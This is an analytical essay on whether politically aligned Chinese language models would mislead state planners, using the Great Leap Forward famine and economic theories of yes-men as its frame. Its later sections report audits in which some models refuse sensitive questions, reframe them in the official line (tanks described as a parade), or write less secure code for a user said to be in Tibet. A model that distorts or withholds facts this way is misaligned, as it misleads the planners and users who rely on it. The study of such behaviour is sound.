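*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) is the best-known version of the argument that AI would mislead the autocrats who use it. The three political scientists treat a government as a feedback system that adopts a policy, finds out how it went, and adjusts. In a democracy, voters, newspapers and opposition parties report when a policy is failing, however imperfectly. An autocrat who has silenced them depends on figures from subordinates, who win promotion when the figures look good. Farrell and his co-authors argue that machine learning does not fix this, because the leader's ideology shapes what officials use it for, which goal it optimises and how they read the results. The data will "likely reflect the leader's prejudices right back at him". Democracies have biased algorithms too, but the people they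 harm can protest in public. In an autocracy the bias can stay invisible, since "officials and algorithms share the same prejudices". The paper lists the famine of 1959 to 1961 among the earlier results of Beijing's "blindness to reality".

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) appeared a few months before ChatGPT. It uses "machine learning" mostly to mean programs that classify and predict, such as those that flag online complaints, and it discusses language models only as a source of disinformation. Farrell later called its arguments "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). He welcomed a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang, who found that censored posts make poor training data. Farrell added that autocracies seem to have a "hidden dependency" on the more accurate information that freer countries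 produce.

He has since extended his view to language models. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare such models with earlier information systems and reject the view that they are intelligent agents. If this account is right, a model mainly reorganises what people have written, so it has little material to draw on where people were afraid to write.

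Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a related argument about surveillance in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Local officials hide incidents when leaders demand stability and inflate threats when leaders demand vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, so the system recorded an infection risk that did not exist. They argue that AI leaves the autocrat's knowledge problem "not solved" but "only masked", because the output looks precise.

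None of these works spells out the argument for a language model that advises planners. It needs four premises:

1. Official doctrine protects some claims that are false, or that nobody may openly test, and that matter for policy.
2. Training makes the model repeat those claims or shield them from contrary evidence.
3. Planners rely on the model's answers.
4. No independent source corrects the error before it does serious damage.

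All four conditions have to hold for the same claim. A protected falsehood about a revolutionary hero won't reduce a harvest, and a false growth rate does little harm if the finance ministry ignores the model that repeats it.

### Economic subjects on which China restricts speech

China's youth unemployment rate is the clearest present-day example. In June 2023 it reached a record 21.3 percent of urban 16-to-24-year-olds in the labour force. The next month Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, estimated in the magazine *Caixin* that the March rate could have been as high as 46.5 percent, rather than the official 19.7, if it included young people who had stopped looking for work. The article soon disappeared from the magazine's website. In August the statistics bureau suspended the series, saying it needed to improve its methods, and published no figures for July to November. The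 series returned in January 2024 without students, at 14.9 percent. There are fair reasons to leave students out, but nobody can compare the new figures directly with the old ones. Officials need that comparison to decide how many university places to fund or how large a hiring programme should be.

Growth is a more sensitive subject. Gao Shanwen, a prominent economist who had advised regulators and top officials, said in 2024 that the economy was probably growing by about 2 percent a year, when the official rate was close to 5. The authorities disciplined him, according to The Straits Times' *Top China economist who questioned official GDP data dies at age 54* (2026). Taiwan's Central News Agency's *曾直言GDP灌水觸怒當局 中國經濟學家高善文癌逝* (2026) says that he estimated growth had been overstated by 10 percentage points over three years, and that his case reinforced the official line of promoting a bright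 economic outlook.

The difference would matter to a planner. An economy that grows by 5 percent a year is 15.8 percent larger after three years, while one that grows by 2 percent is 6.1 percent larger. If Gao was right, official figures made the economy look about 9 percent bigger than it was, and a debt that seemed to be 60 percent of annual output was about 65 percent. He may have been wrong, and economists outside China disagree about how far to trust the official rate. But after what happened to him, fewer economists in China will publish such estimates, so a model trained on Chinese text will have fewer to learn from.

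Other restrictions concern mood more than numbers. On 22 September 2025, China's internet regulator began a two-month campaign against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions", according to the China Media Project. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent lists economic rumours and "defeatist narratives like 'effort is useless'" among its targets. The New York Times' *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics* reports that platforms suspended or banned well-known commentators, two of whom had tens of millions of followers. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's War on Negative Energy* links part of the campaign to high unemployment.

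A hundred thousand posts from one province about the pointlessness of hard work may be the first sign of a collapsing job market, even though a planner could learn nothing from any one of them. Farrell, Newman and Wallace mention speculation in a 2013 study that China had been slow to remove online complaints because the leadership found them useful. A campaign against online gloom removes some of that information.

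Zero-COVID, the policy of stopping every outbreak with lockdowns and mass testing, comes closest to the conditions of 1958. In May 2022 the Party's top leaders told officials to fight any speech that doubted or denied the policy. When the head of the World Health Organization called it unsustainable that month, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. Planners still had to weigh spending on tests against spending on vaccines for the elderly, and another month of closed factories against a wave of infections. A state-aligned adviser with no access to public criticism of the policy would have had a poor basis for comparing those options. Beijing dropped most of the controls on 7 December 2022, after protests in many cities, and then suppressed public discussion of the protests, as Anastasopoulos and Lian note.

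The objection to all these examples is that the controls are incomplete. In November 2026 the propaganda department of Zhejiang province published an article dismissing talk of "downgraded consumption", the habit of buying cheaper goods and putting off large purchases, as based on "a false premise". China Digital Times' *Translations About "Downgraded Consumption"* (2026) archived four replies. One blogger contrasted the department's upbeat account with the anxiety of households, and another listed the tactics state media use to steer economic debate. Another of the replies, a satire, has since disappeared. A model trained on the Chinese web could learn from the replies as well as from the propaganda, and ministries have internal reports that the public never sees.

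So doctrine shields fewer economic ideas from criticism than it did under Mao. Present restrictions mostly hide how badly an economy is doing and seldom prescribe a theory of how it works. A model subject to them would be able to explain why a subsidy failed but would underestimate the size of a slump. That defect is narrower but still harmful, since false figures did much of the damage in 1959.

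### Two advisers and a field of rice

Suppose a planner at the end of 1958 asks two advisers whether to believe a rice yield reported from Guangdong of 60,437 jin per mu, roughly 450 tonnes per hectare. One adviser has learned only from that year's Chinese press, while the other has also learned from modern agronomy.

The adviser that knows only the newspapers has seen rice claims climb all summer, so the latest figure fits the trend. In December the press announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, or about 2.9 tonnes per hectare sown, and the adviser could find it odd that the Guangdong field had supposedly produced some 150 times as much per hectare. But the newspapers presented these fields as marvels, so their readers would expect a huge gap between them and the average.

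Scientific arguments would not necessarily help either, because the press published one that supported very high yields. In June 1958 the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen wrote in *China Youth Daily* that if crops used 30 percent of the sunlight falling on them, yields could be more than twenty times the 2,000 jin per mu then being reported. An adviser that reasoned carefully from this premise would find a yield of 60,437 jin per mu high but not absurd.

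The adviser that knows agronomy can compare the claim with real crops. In 2017 a trial plot of hybrid rice in Hebei yielded about 17.2 tonnes per hectare, one of the highest well-documented yields. Yuan Longping, the breeder who developed hybrid rice, openly disbelieved an Indian farmer's 2011 claim of 22.4 tonnes. The yield reported in Guangdong is about 26 times the Hebei yield and 20 times the disputed Indian one.

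The same adviser can also check Qian's premise:

- Over a four-month season, a square metre of rice field receives roughly 2,200 megajoules of sunlight.
- The reported yield is 45 kilograms of grain per square metre. At about 15 megajoules per kilogram, that grain contains some 680 megajoules, or about 30 percent of the sunlight.
- Plants such as rice can in theory store at most about 4.6 percent of the sunlight, and only around half of that ends up in the grain.
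- The ceiling is therefore about 3.4 kilograms per square metre, or 34 tonnes per hectare.

The adviser trained on newspapers would need at least one fact from outside them to object with any confidence, such as the weight of a harvest measured by someone with no reason to exaggerate, or the true efficiency of photosynthesis. Adding ten times as many newspapers from 1958 would only repeat the same claims. A more intelligent adviser would do no better, because it would still lack the measurement.

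On rice, any large language model today resembles the adviser with agronomy, because its training text includes a great deal of crop science. But if fine-tuning had trained it to treat doubts about official harvests as harm to the national image, it might omit them, and the planner could get the same useless answer from both advisers. China's growth rate has no equivalent of the 34-tonne ceiling. A model can check official growth against figures for electricity use, tax receipts or imports, but growth rates of 2 percent and 5 percent are both physically possible. Political control is more likely to mislead a capable model on questions like this, where no physical limit rules out a false answer.

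Some direct evidence shows that official text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pre-training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After only 6,400 articles, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on the most scripted news answered that China was a democracy. Ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The experiment used a small, old model and questions about politics, so it does not show that the same training would distort a forecast of tax revenue.

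The record of Chinese models since 2025 is evidence against this. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* cites a prediction by the economist Xu Chenggang that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching "the level of ChatGPT". DeepSeek's R1 proved him wrong in January 2025. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that models can retain censored facts even when they refuse to give them or misstate them. Censorship evidently doesn't make a model incapable in general. But the argument about planning requires only that a capable model mislead people on a few protected subjects, and general ability is little evidence of whether it does.

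### Reliance and correction

Chinese officials have been encouraged to rely on these models since early 2025. *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (The Star, 2025) reports that cadres in the city of Laibin were told to "apply artificial intelligence to assist in decision-making", and that the Party newspaper in Foshan promoted DeepSeek for the same purpose. Thome (2025) reports in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* that at least 72 local governments had deployed the model by March 2025.

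However, deploying a model does not mean that officials rely on it. Thome found that use was still limited to customer and business services. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* suggests that some local projects may have been attention-seeking and "more symbolic than substantive", and the foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes Chinese policy experts who warn of hype around language models. An official who answers for a budget has good reason to distrust a chatbot's figures.

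Distrusting a model protects officials less than they might expect. Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin distrusted the harvest reports of 1958 and still badly overestimated the harvest. An official who distrusts a model but has no other estimate is in much the same position. A model can also influence a plan without anyone consulting it on the decision. If a junior clerk uses one to draft the briefing, the minister reads the model's framing of the problem under the clerk's name.

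The claim that nothing would correct the error is harder to defend. Farrell, Newman and Wallace base it on the lack of a free press and opposition. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, adds a mechanism. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but means he would lose more if he later fell from power. He therefore picks loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes more mistakes. The paper cites the Great Leap as a case in which better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop the leader's decision. If that is right, an honest model would not help much either. An official who got the correct harvest figure from it would still have to choose, as Peng Dehuai did at Lushan, between staying silent and risking punishment for speaking up.

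China now has checks that it lacked in 1959, such as market prices for food, private firms that fail visibly, and satellite images that let foreign analysts estimate harvests. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments also quietly run opinion polls for officials to read. These checks make a famine caused by false harvest reports very unlikely, but they work less well for errors that take years to show, such as unpayable local debt. Zero-COVID lasted almost three years, and the signal that helped end it came from street protests.

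### How official documents could train the next model

A state-aligned model can also weaken the sources that might correct it. Suppose a county office uses one to draft its annual employment report, and the draft describes the job market in the approved terms. An official changes a few numbers, and the office publishes the report on its website. A developer later collects the site as training data, perhaps rating it highly because a government wrote it. The next model learns the approved description from what looks like independent evidence, and another office uses that model to draft its own report the following year. A planner who checks the model's answer against the county's report would find that they agree, without knowing that an earlier model had drafted the report.

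Parts of this loop already exist. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, counts eleven major Chinese media outlets that by mid-2024 had set up studios for AI-generated content or worked with others to create such content or language models. Official wording also spreads well beyond official websites. Only 12 percent of the documents in which Waight and colleagues found text matching state-coordinated media came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

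A simple model shows when the loop makes matters worse. Let p be the share of training documents on some subject that state the official claim, and h the share of human-written documents that do. Let m be the share of new documents that a language model writes. Finally, let a be the share of its documents in which alignment imposes the official claim whatever the training text contained. In the rest, the model repeats the claim as often as it met it. If each new model trains on the latest round of documents, then

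p(next) = (1 − m) · h + m · [a + (1 − a) · p].

With invented numbers, and 60 percent of documents stating the claim at the start, the results are:

| Written by a model (m) | Claim imposed by alignment (a) | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 20% | 67.2% | 72.4% | 85.7% |

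Each generation of alignment makes the official claim slightly more common, and the total increase is much larger when people write only a tenth of the documents. Recycling text alone would not make the claim more common. The calculation leaves out anything officials learn from the models and repeat in their own writing, which would also raise h.

Developers can interrupt the loop by keeping older human text in their training data and filtering out AI-generated text. Chinese rules have helped with the filtering since September 2025 by requiring services to label AI-generated content. But the label may be lost once an official pastes the draft into a document and issues it under the county's name. A steady supply of reports by people who have counted the unemployed or weighed the grain themselves is a more dependable remedy.

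## The case that these models would not repeat the errors

There are three independent reasons to doubt that state-aligned models would lead China into another disaster like the Great Leap Forward famine. The doctrine that Chinese models must uphold is much narrower than the doctrine of 1958. A model has no career to protect, so it has no motive of its own to flatter anyone. And China's rulers and institutions may have contributed more to the famine than bad advice did.

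### The Party's verdict on the Great Leap Forward

The Chinese government no longer requires agronomists to believe that rice plants do not compete with one another. Its national standard for chatbots, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), requires providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge".

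Official doctrine also treats the Great Leap Forward as a mistake. In June 1981 the Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on the Party's history since 1949. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader at the time, presided over the drafting with Hu Yaobang, according to the introductory note to Deng's *Remarks On Successive Drafts of the "Resolution On Certain Questions"* (1981). In the English text on the USC US-China Institute's website, the Party admits that it began the campaign "without careful investigation and study and without prior experimentation". It blames excessive targets, arbitrary orders and boastfulness, and describes Mao and other leaders as smug and impatient for quick results. It also withdraws the charges against Peng Dehuai, the defence minister who had criticised the campaign, and concedes that the attack on him prolonged the errors. The Party holds Mao chiefly, but not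 solely, responsible.

A model that recited this account would comply with the rules and still give a planner useful warnings, such as to try a policy in a few counties first and not to dismiss a minister who objects. The Party's 2021 resolution, also on the USC US-China Institute's site, still lists the Great Leap Forward and the people's communes among the Party's mistakes, though in a single sentence.

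The 1981 resolution's passage on 1959 to 1961 refers to "serious losses to our country and people" but mentions neither famine nor deaths. The Party also criticised the pace of its farm policy more than the idea behind it. It regretted rushing farmers into cooperatives after 1955 but called the change a historic victory. The economists An, Li and Yang argue instead that collective farming itself lowered productivity. A planner who learned only from the resolution might conclude that China should have pooled its farms more slowly. But the Party broke up the communes within a few years, so officials can depart from the text more freely than a model trained to uphold it.

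### Historical nihilism

The Party also limits how far anyone may take the lesson. In its 1981 resolution, it forbids whitewashing mistakes but also calls denying its achievements a "no less serious error". Officials call such denial "historical nihilism", a phrase that refers to public doubt about the Party's description of past events (Taipei Times, 2021).

In April 2021 China's internet regulator opened a hotline for reporting historical nihilism. According to Chinascope, the regulator accused people with ulterior motives of spreading falsehoods under the banner of "reflecting on history" and "recovering the truth". An honest historian of the famine might use the same words to describe her work. Mai reports in *China deletes 2 million online posts for 'historical nihilism'* that the regulator oversaw the deletion of more than two million posts with "harmful" discussion of history in the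 run-up to the Party's centenary that July. Since March 2021 the criminal law has also punished slander of "heroes and martyrs" with up to three years in prison. The translator David Cowhig discusses such cases in *2026: PRC Prosecutions for Incorrect Views on Chinese History* (Cowhig, 2026) and considers them gentler than the practice under Mao, when thinking the wrong thoughts was itself a crime.

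Under these rules, a model can still call the Great Leap a mistake, but the rules affect what else it can say. If a planner asks whether a new campaign with ambitious local targets could fail as the Great Leap did, a compliant model can warn about excessive targets, because the Party does so itself. It is less likely to add that the Party had silenced the people who could have reported the shortage, although the evidence Fan and colleagues collected suggests this. The planner would then check the targets and overlook the reporting system.

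Some of the gaps may come from the witnesses themselves. *State Repression and Selective Expression* (Rothschild, 2025) uses more than 300 interviews with famine survivors to study how repression affects the way they speak about a regime still in power. If survivors hold back, a model trained on their accounts will miss what they left out, even if no censor has altered the text.

The ban on historical nihilism helps a planner in one way, by making a compliant model less likely to revive the 1958 theory. The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014) describes guidance that required ideological workers to contain both the liberals who attacked Mao's era and the neo-Maoists who attacked the market reforms that followed. A compliant model should therefore not praise the communes at the expense of today's markets.

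The limits have also shifted. The official name for the famine was long the "Three Years of Natural Disasters", but ChinaFile's *The Great Leap from Myth to History* describes a period when Chinese scholars and commentators began to discuss it more openly. Internet users were outraged when the head of the *People's Daily* in Gansu province disputed accounts of the famine. Some of that discussion is probably still in the training data.

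The argument from narrow doctrine is convincing for agronomy but weaker for questions about why governments fail, which matter just as much to someone designing a national campaign. The standard also treats factual errors more leniently than political ones. The provider must relabel a batch of fine-tuning data if a check finds inaccurate examples, but must discard the batch if the check finds illegal or unhealthy content.

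### No career to protect

In 1958 a Chinese official could be promoted for reporting a high harvest or lose his career for reporting a low one. Nobody can promote a language model or send it to a labour camp. If a planner gives it a county's report of a 200-ton harvest and independent evidence that the harvest was 100 tons, it has nothing to gain by preferring the report.

Today's planners have far more independent evidence than Mao's did. Green leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so a satellite that measures both can show how densely a crop is growing. Analysts convert this density into tons using fields whose harvest they know. Market prices provide another check. Each week, a model connected to these sources could compare them with the reports from every county in China.

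Some officials already make such comparisons by hand. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that he judged the local economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. According to a leaked diplomatic cable, he called the province's GDP figures "man-made". A language model could make the same comparisons for thousands of places at once.

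Measurements are harder to fake than reports, but officials have faked them. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to lower the pollution readings, and a court convicted them the following year. Satellite estimates of harvests can be wrong in a less obvious way. If analysts convert greenness into tons using official harvest figures that are a quarter too high, their estimates will also be about a quarter too high and will appear to confirm the reports.

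A larger problem is that the model's developer does have something to lose, because it needs the regulator's approval to offer a public chatbot. Suppose the company earns one yuan when its model answers candidly about a province's failing economy, but would lose a million yuan if the regulator objected. It then profits from candour only if the chance of an objection is below one in a million. The company's calculation leaves out the benefit to an official who might have acted on the warning.

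Companies can also respond to pressure before receiving a specific order. In April 2021 Zhuang Rongwen, then head of the internet regulator, wrote that China must "dare to brandish the sword" against historical nihilism. Douban, Douyin, Toutiao and Weibo soon announced their own campaigns, according to Coda Story. Zhuang is now a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. In an article translated in *2026: PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026), he reports that regulators also acted against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025. Those totals cover all kinds of banned content, but they give companies good reason to take his essays seriously.

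Through fine-tuning on ratings that favour the official line, this pressure can reach the model without giving it any motive.

A county official in 1958 had to claim more wheat than his neighbours. A software company in Hangzhou has a reason to make its model avoid certain subjects or describe them in approved terms, but it gains nothing from exaggerating the harvest of a county in Henan. Replacing some of the officials who pass reports upwards with a model could therefore reduce the distortion of information, even with these political restrictions.

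### Prendergast's theory of yes-men

The remaining argument is that the damage depends more on what a ruler does with advice than on the advice itself. Two economic theories help explain how.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed why an employee might tell the boss what she already thinks. In the economist Robin Hanson's summary (*Why Yes Men*, Overcoming Bias), a boss wants to know some quantity, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can investigate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his finding, while the boss has only a rough estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true value, she can judge the worker only by how close his report comes to her estimate. The worker then gains by finding out what she believes and moving his report towards it. This reward scheme is enough to make him conform, even if he isn't lazy or dishonest by nature. Prendergast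 found that a firm may do better to drop performance pay altogether and accept less effort in return for honesty.

A simplified equation, which is not Prendergast's own, shows the effect on a single report:

report = (1 − w) × evidence + w × superior's belief.

Here w is the weight that the subordinate gives to the superior's belief, from 0 for a fully honest report to 1 for pure flattery. If the evidence points to a harvest of 200, the superior believes it is 1,000, and w is 0.5, the subordinate reports 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 600.

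A superior who knows w can undo the distortion by solving the equation for the evidence: (600 − 0.5 × 1,000) / 0.5 = 200. One who takes the report at face value believes the harvest is three times as large as the evidence indicates. A superior who suspects flattery but misjudges its extent can also be badly wrong.

| Weight the superior assumes | Harvest the superior infers from a report of 600 |
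|---|---|
| 0 (trusts the report) | 600 |
| 0.3 | 429 |
| 0.4 | 333 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 200 |
| 0.6 | 0 |

Fan and colleagues point out that in Prendergast's theory the superior allows for flattery, so although information is lost, decisions are not consistently wrong in one direction. They suggest that Mao did not allow for it enough, probably because he wanted the figures to be true.

A long hierarchy makes it harder for a leader to correct distorted reports. Suppose the true figure is 200, the leader believes it is 1,000, and four levels of officials each move the figure halfway towards his belief. The 200 becomes 600, then 800, 900 and 950. The leader could in theory work back to 200, but an error of 10 in the final report would put his answer off by 160. A model that read village records directly would remove several of these steps, and this may be the best practical reason for a government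 to use one.

A state-aligned model is biased toward official doctrine rather than a superior's beliefs. In some ways this bias is easier to correct for than a person's. The state publishes its doctrine, and a ministry can test the model on a few hundred past harvests whose true size it knows, then measure the bias in the answers. A county secretary would notice such a test and report accurately until it ended. But the model's bias may differ from one subject to the next, and the ministry can't measure it where nobody knows the truth. If the model refuses to answer, the ministry also has no estimate to correct.

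Hanson criticizes Prendergast's theory because a boss in the position it describes ought to hide her opinion until the report arrives, whereas real bosses who like yes-men make their opinions plain. He suspects they want their own superiors to see that the staff agree with them. His explanation fits a state that publishes its doctrine and then tests whether models conform to it. Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute the theory itself in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a well-designed contract can induce a worker both to work hard and to report truthfully. A government could similarly pay developers according to how accurate their models' forecasts proved. That might work for harvests, which are eventually weighed, but it would not work for harm to the national image, where the only measure is an official's opinion.

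### Why a ruler might choose worse advisers

The boss Prendergast describes wants the truth but has trouble getting it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, instead describes a ruler who deliberately chooses advisers who know less.

In their model, a ruler is sometimes vulnerable to an opponent and sometimes safe, but cannot tell which. He can adopt a safe policy, which is costly, or a risky one, which costs nothing. He loses power only if he chooses the risky policy while vulnerable. An adviser receives a signal about the danger, and the more competent he is, the more often the signal is right. He can report it honestly and collect his wage, or tell a vulnerable ruler that all is well in the hope of a reward from the opponent. If the ruler survives, he punishes the adviser for the lie.

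Competent advisers are more dangerous because they can be surer of their ground. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 30 percent of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment for lying is 4. Egorov and Sonin's formula then gives these results:

| How often the adviser's signal is right | His confidence, after a sign of danger, that the ruler is vulnerable | Smallest reward that would tempt him to lie |
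|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | about 8.8 |
| 95% | 89% | about 1.6 |

The weaker adviser stays loyal largely because he doesn't trust his own judgement. A ruler who could lose office and retire in peace will accept some risk of betrayal in return for good advice, but a ruler who expects to be executed if he loses office will pick the adviser who knows less, and will make more mistakes as a result.

A ruler who kills or jails a defeated rival moves towards this second position, because his reputation will make whoever overthrows him treat him as too dangerous to spare. The model always has one equilibrium in which every new ruler represses the last, because each expects the same treatment whatever he does. It can also have a peaceful equilibrium, in which losers survive and rulers can risk having good advisers.

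Egorov and Sonin support the theory with examples. Putin has appointed as many as seven of his former bodyguards to high government posts. Franco brought in competent economic reformers in the late 1950s, after repression in Spain had fallen sharply. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), an article by one of the two economists in The Moscow Times, cites Hitler, who late in the war replaced professional military leaders with old Nazi Party colleagues. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the press, which dictators restrict even though this makes their bureaucracies less efficient.

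The Great Leap fits this theory only in part. Mao was not a weak ruler in 1958, and he kept able men in the leadership, including Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, even after humiliating them over economic planning. In 1980, during the drafting of the resolution on Party history, Deng recalled that he, Liu Shaoqi and Zhou had not objected to the campaign, and that Chen "didn't say anything either". Competent people who keep quiet are closer to Prendergast's yes-men than to Egorov and Sonin's weak advisers. The theory better fits what happened after the Lushan meeting of 1959, when Mao replaced Peng with the more compliant Lin Biao.

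Egorov and Sonin describe a trade-off between loyalty and competence in human advisers, who may betray a ruler for a reward from the opposition. The opposition cannot win over a language model this way, so by their reasoning a ruler could use a highly competent one without fearing betrayal. That would remove the trade-off, and autocrats would gain more from such models than leaders who can already safely appoint honest ministers. But people still have to run the model, and an opponent could bribe them. A general could also use the model to learn where the regime is weak. An insecure ruler therefore has a reason to keep the best model for himself and give his planners a restricted one.

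### When better advice would help

If rulers choose how good their advice is, an honest model may change little. A ruler can ignore it, as Mao ignored Peng's letter, or replace it. Replacing a model is much easier than purging a minister, since the ministry only has to change supplier or ask for more fine-tuning. A distorted model may likewise do little harm under a ruler who wants the truth, because that ruler can discount its answers or look elsewhere, as Mao eventually did.

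Better information can change policy even when the rulers and institutions stay the same. China's leaders changed course once they learned the truth about the famine in late 1960. A trustworthy warning a year earlier might have saved several million lives, provided that somebody dared to deliver it and Mao was willing to listen.

### What each argument predicts

If the doctrine is as narrow as its wording suggests, a state-aligned model's errors should cluster around leaders, territory and Party history. Its answers about fertiliser, bridge loads or the price of pork should be as accurate as those of a comparable model without political alignment. Growth, unemployment and local debt are a harder test, because the truth about them can embarrass the government even though the rules don't mention them. If the model's answers on these subjects get vaguer as conditions worsen, the argument fails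 where planners most need help.

A researcher could test whether having no career to protect makes a model honest by giving it an inflated harvest report and a much lower satellite estimate, then changing only the place name. A model free of political pressure should point out the mismatch as readily for a county in Henan as for a district in India. If the pressure has moved from officials to developers, the model should be less likely to point it out for Henan, and even less likely after a regulator's campaign.

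If the argument about rulers and institutions is right, the choice of model will matter less than who uses it. Two ministries with the same model should perform differently if one minister rewards officials for reporting bad news and the other punishes them. Giving the second ministry an uncensored model should hardly change its decisions. This prediction is the hardest to check from outside, because it depends on what officials do with the model's answers.

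## How far political alignment spreads in a model's answers

Political alignment affects a Chinese model's answers most on Chinese politics, less on politics elsewhere, and least on economics and technology. The wording of the rules suggests the same order, but there are exceptions. A question about Taiwanese food can produce a statement on sovereignty, and one Chinese model wrote less secure computer code when researchers told it the customer was in Tibet. A planner needs to know how common such exceptions are, but researchers have tested answers about dissidents and protests much more thoroughly than answers about harvests or budgets.

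### Questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed posts about on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports on China, and from Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had individually blocked. For almost every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

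When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

The models differed less in accuracy. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed about 8 percent of the time, within the range of OpenAI's models. Some answers failed because they left out important facts. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, but didn't mention the Great Firewall. Other answers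 contained false claims, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That error could come from ignorance as easily as from censorship.

The results count against two innocent explanations for the gap in refusals. If the gap came only from Chinese-language training text, the Chinese models should refuse far less in English. They did refuse somewhat less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were simply weaker, they should also do badly on the 30 mildest questions, which cover subjects that people in China can discuss in public, but the gap shrank on those questions.

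Pan and Xu don't claim that regulation caused the refusals, because they could only compare existing models. For example, ChatGLM dates from before the 2023 Measures took effect and refused least of the four Chinese models, but its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. Three of the four models date from 2023 and the other from early 2025, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to what an official would see today.

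### From refusal to reframing

Most newer Chinese models refuse much less often. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the benchmarking firm Vals AI, tested models current in October 2026, including Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. The other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed the official position. They could also be blunt, as when GLM-5.3 Flash was asked whether China violates human rights, answered "Yes" and pointed to documentation by the United Nations.

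The change from refusal to reframing is easiest to see within one family of models. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that accept both images and text, including four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. They showed the models images such as the 1989 photograph of a man facing a column of tanks, and asked about people and events by name. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then judged each answer, recording refusals separately from framing that advanced the government's narrative.

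| Qwen generation | Answers that reframed | Answers that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Over the same four generations, the typical answer became about four times longer. Across all the models, most reframed answers replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. For example, a column of tanks became a military parade, and a detention facility in Xinjiang became a vocational training centre. Four generations are too few to establish a trend statistically, and the models also differ in size and design. All four are small enough to run on a home computer.

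The true rates of reframing are probably higher. Three human experts checked 200 of the answers. A majority of them agreed with 86 percent of Claude's reframing flags, but Claude flagged only 44 percent of the answers that the majority considered reframed. Across all nine models, Claude flagged 10.9 percent of answers. If its error rates were the same for all those answers, the experts would have flagged about 21 percent (10.9 × 0.86 / 0.44). That figure is rough, because the experts often disagreed about what counts as reframing.

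For a planner, the rise in reframing matters more than the fall in refusals. Yang and colleagues found that a keyword search detected 73 percent of refusals but less than 5 percent of reframed answers. A ministry that vetted new models by counting refusals would have concluded that Qwen was becoming more open, even though its rate of reframing rose sevenfold. The problem is worse when a program compiles hundreds of answers into a briefing and nobody reads them individually. The program can easily flag a refusal for an official to follow up, but it includes reframed answers along with the good ones.

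Consumer chatbots, at least, still refuse some questions. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots declined to answer. A chatbot usually has filters that the model on its own lacks, which may be why this audit found so many more refusals than Ozerov did.

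### Language, location and use as an agent

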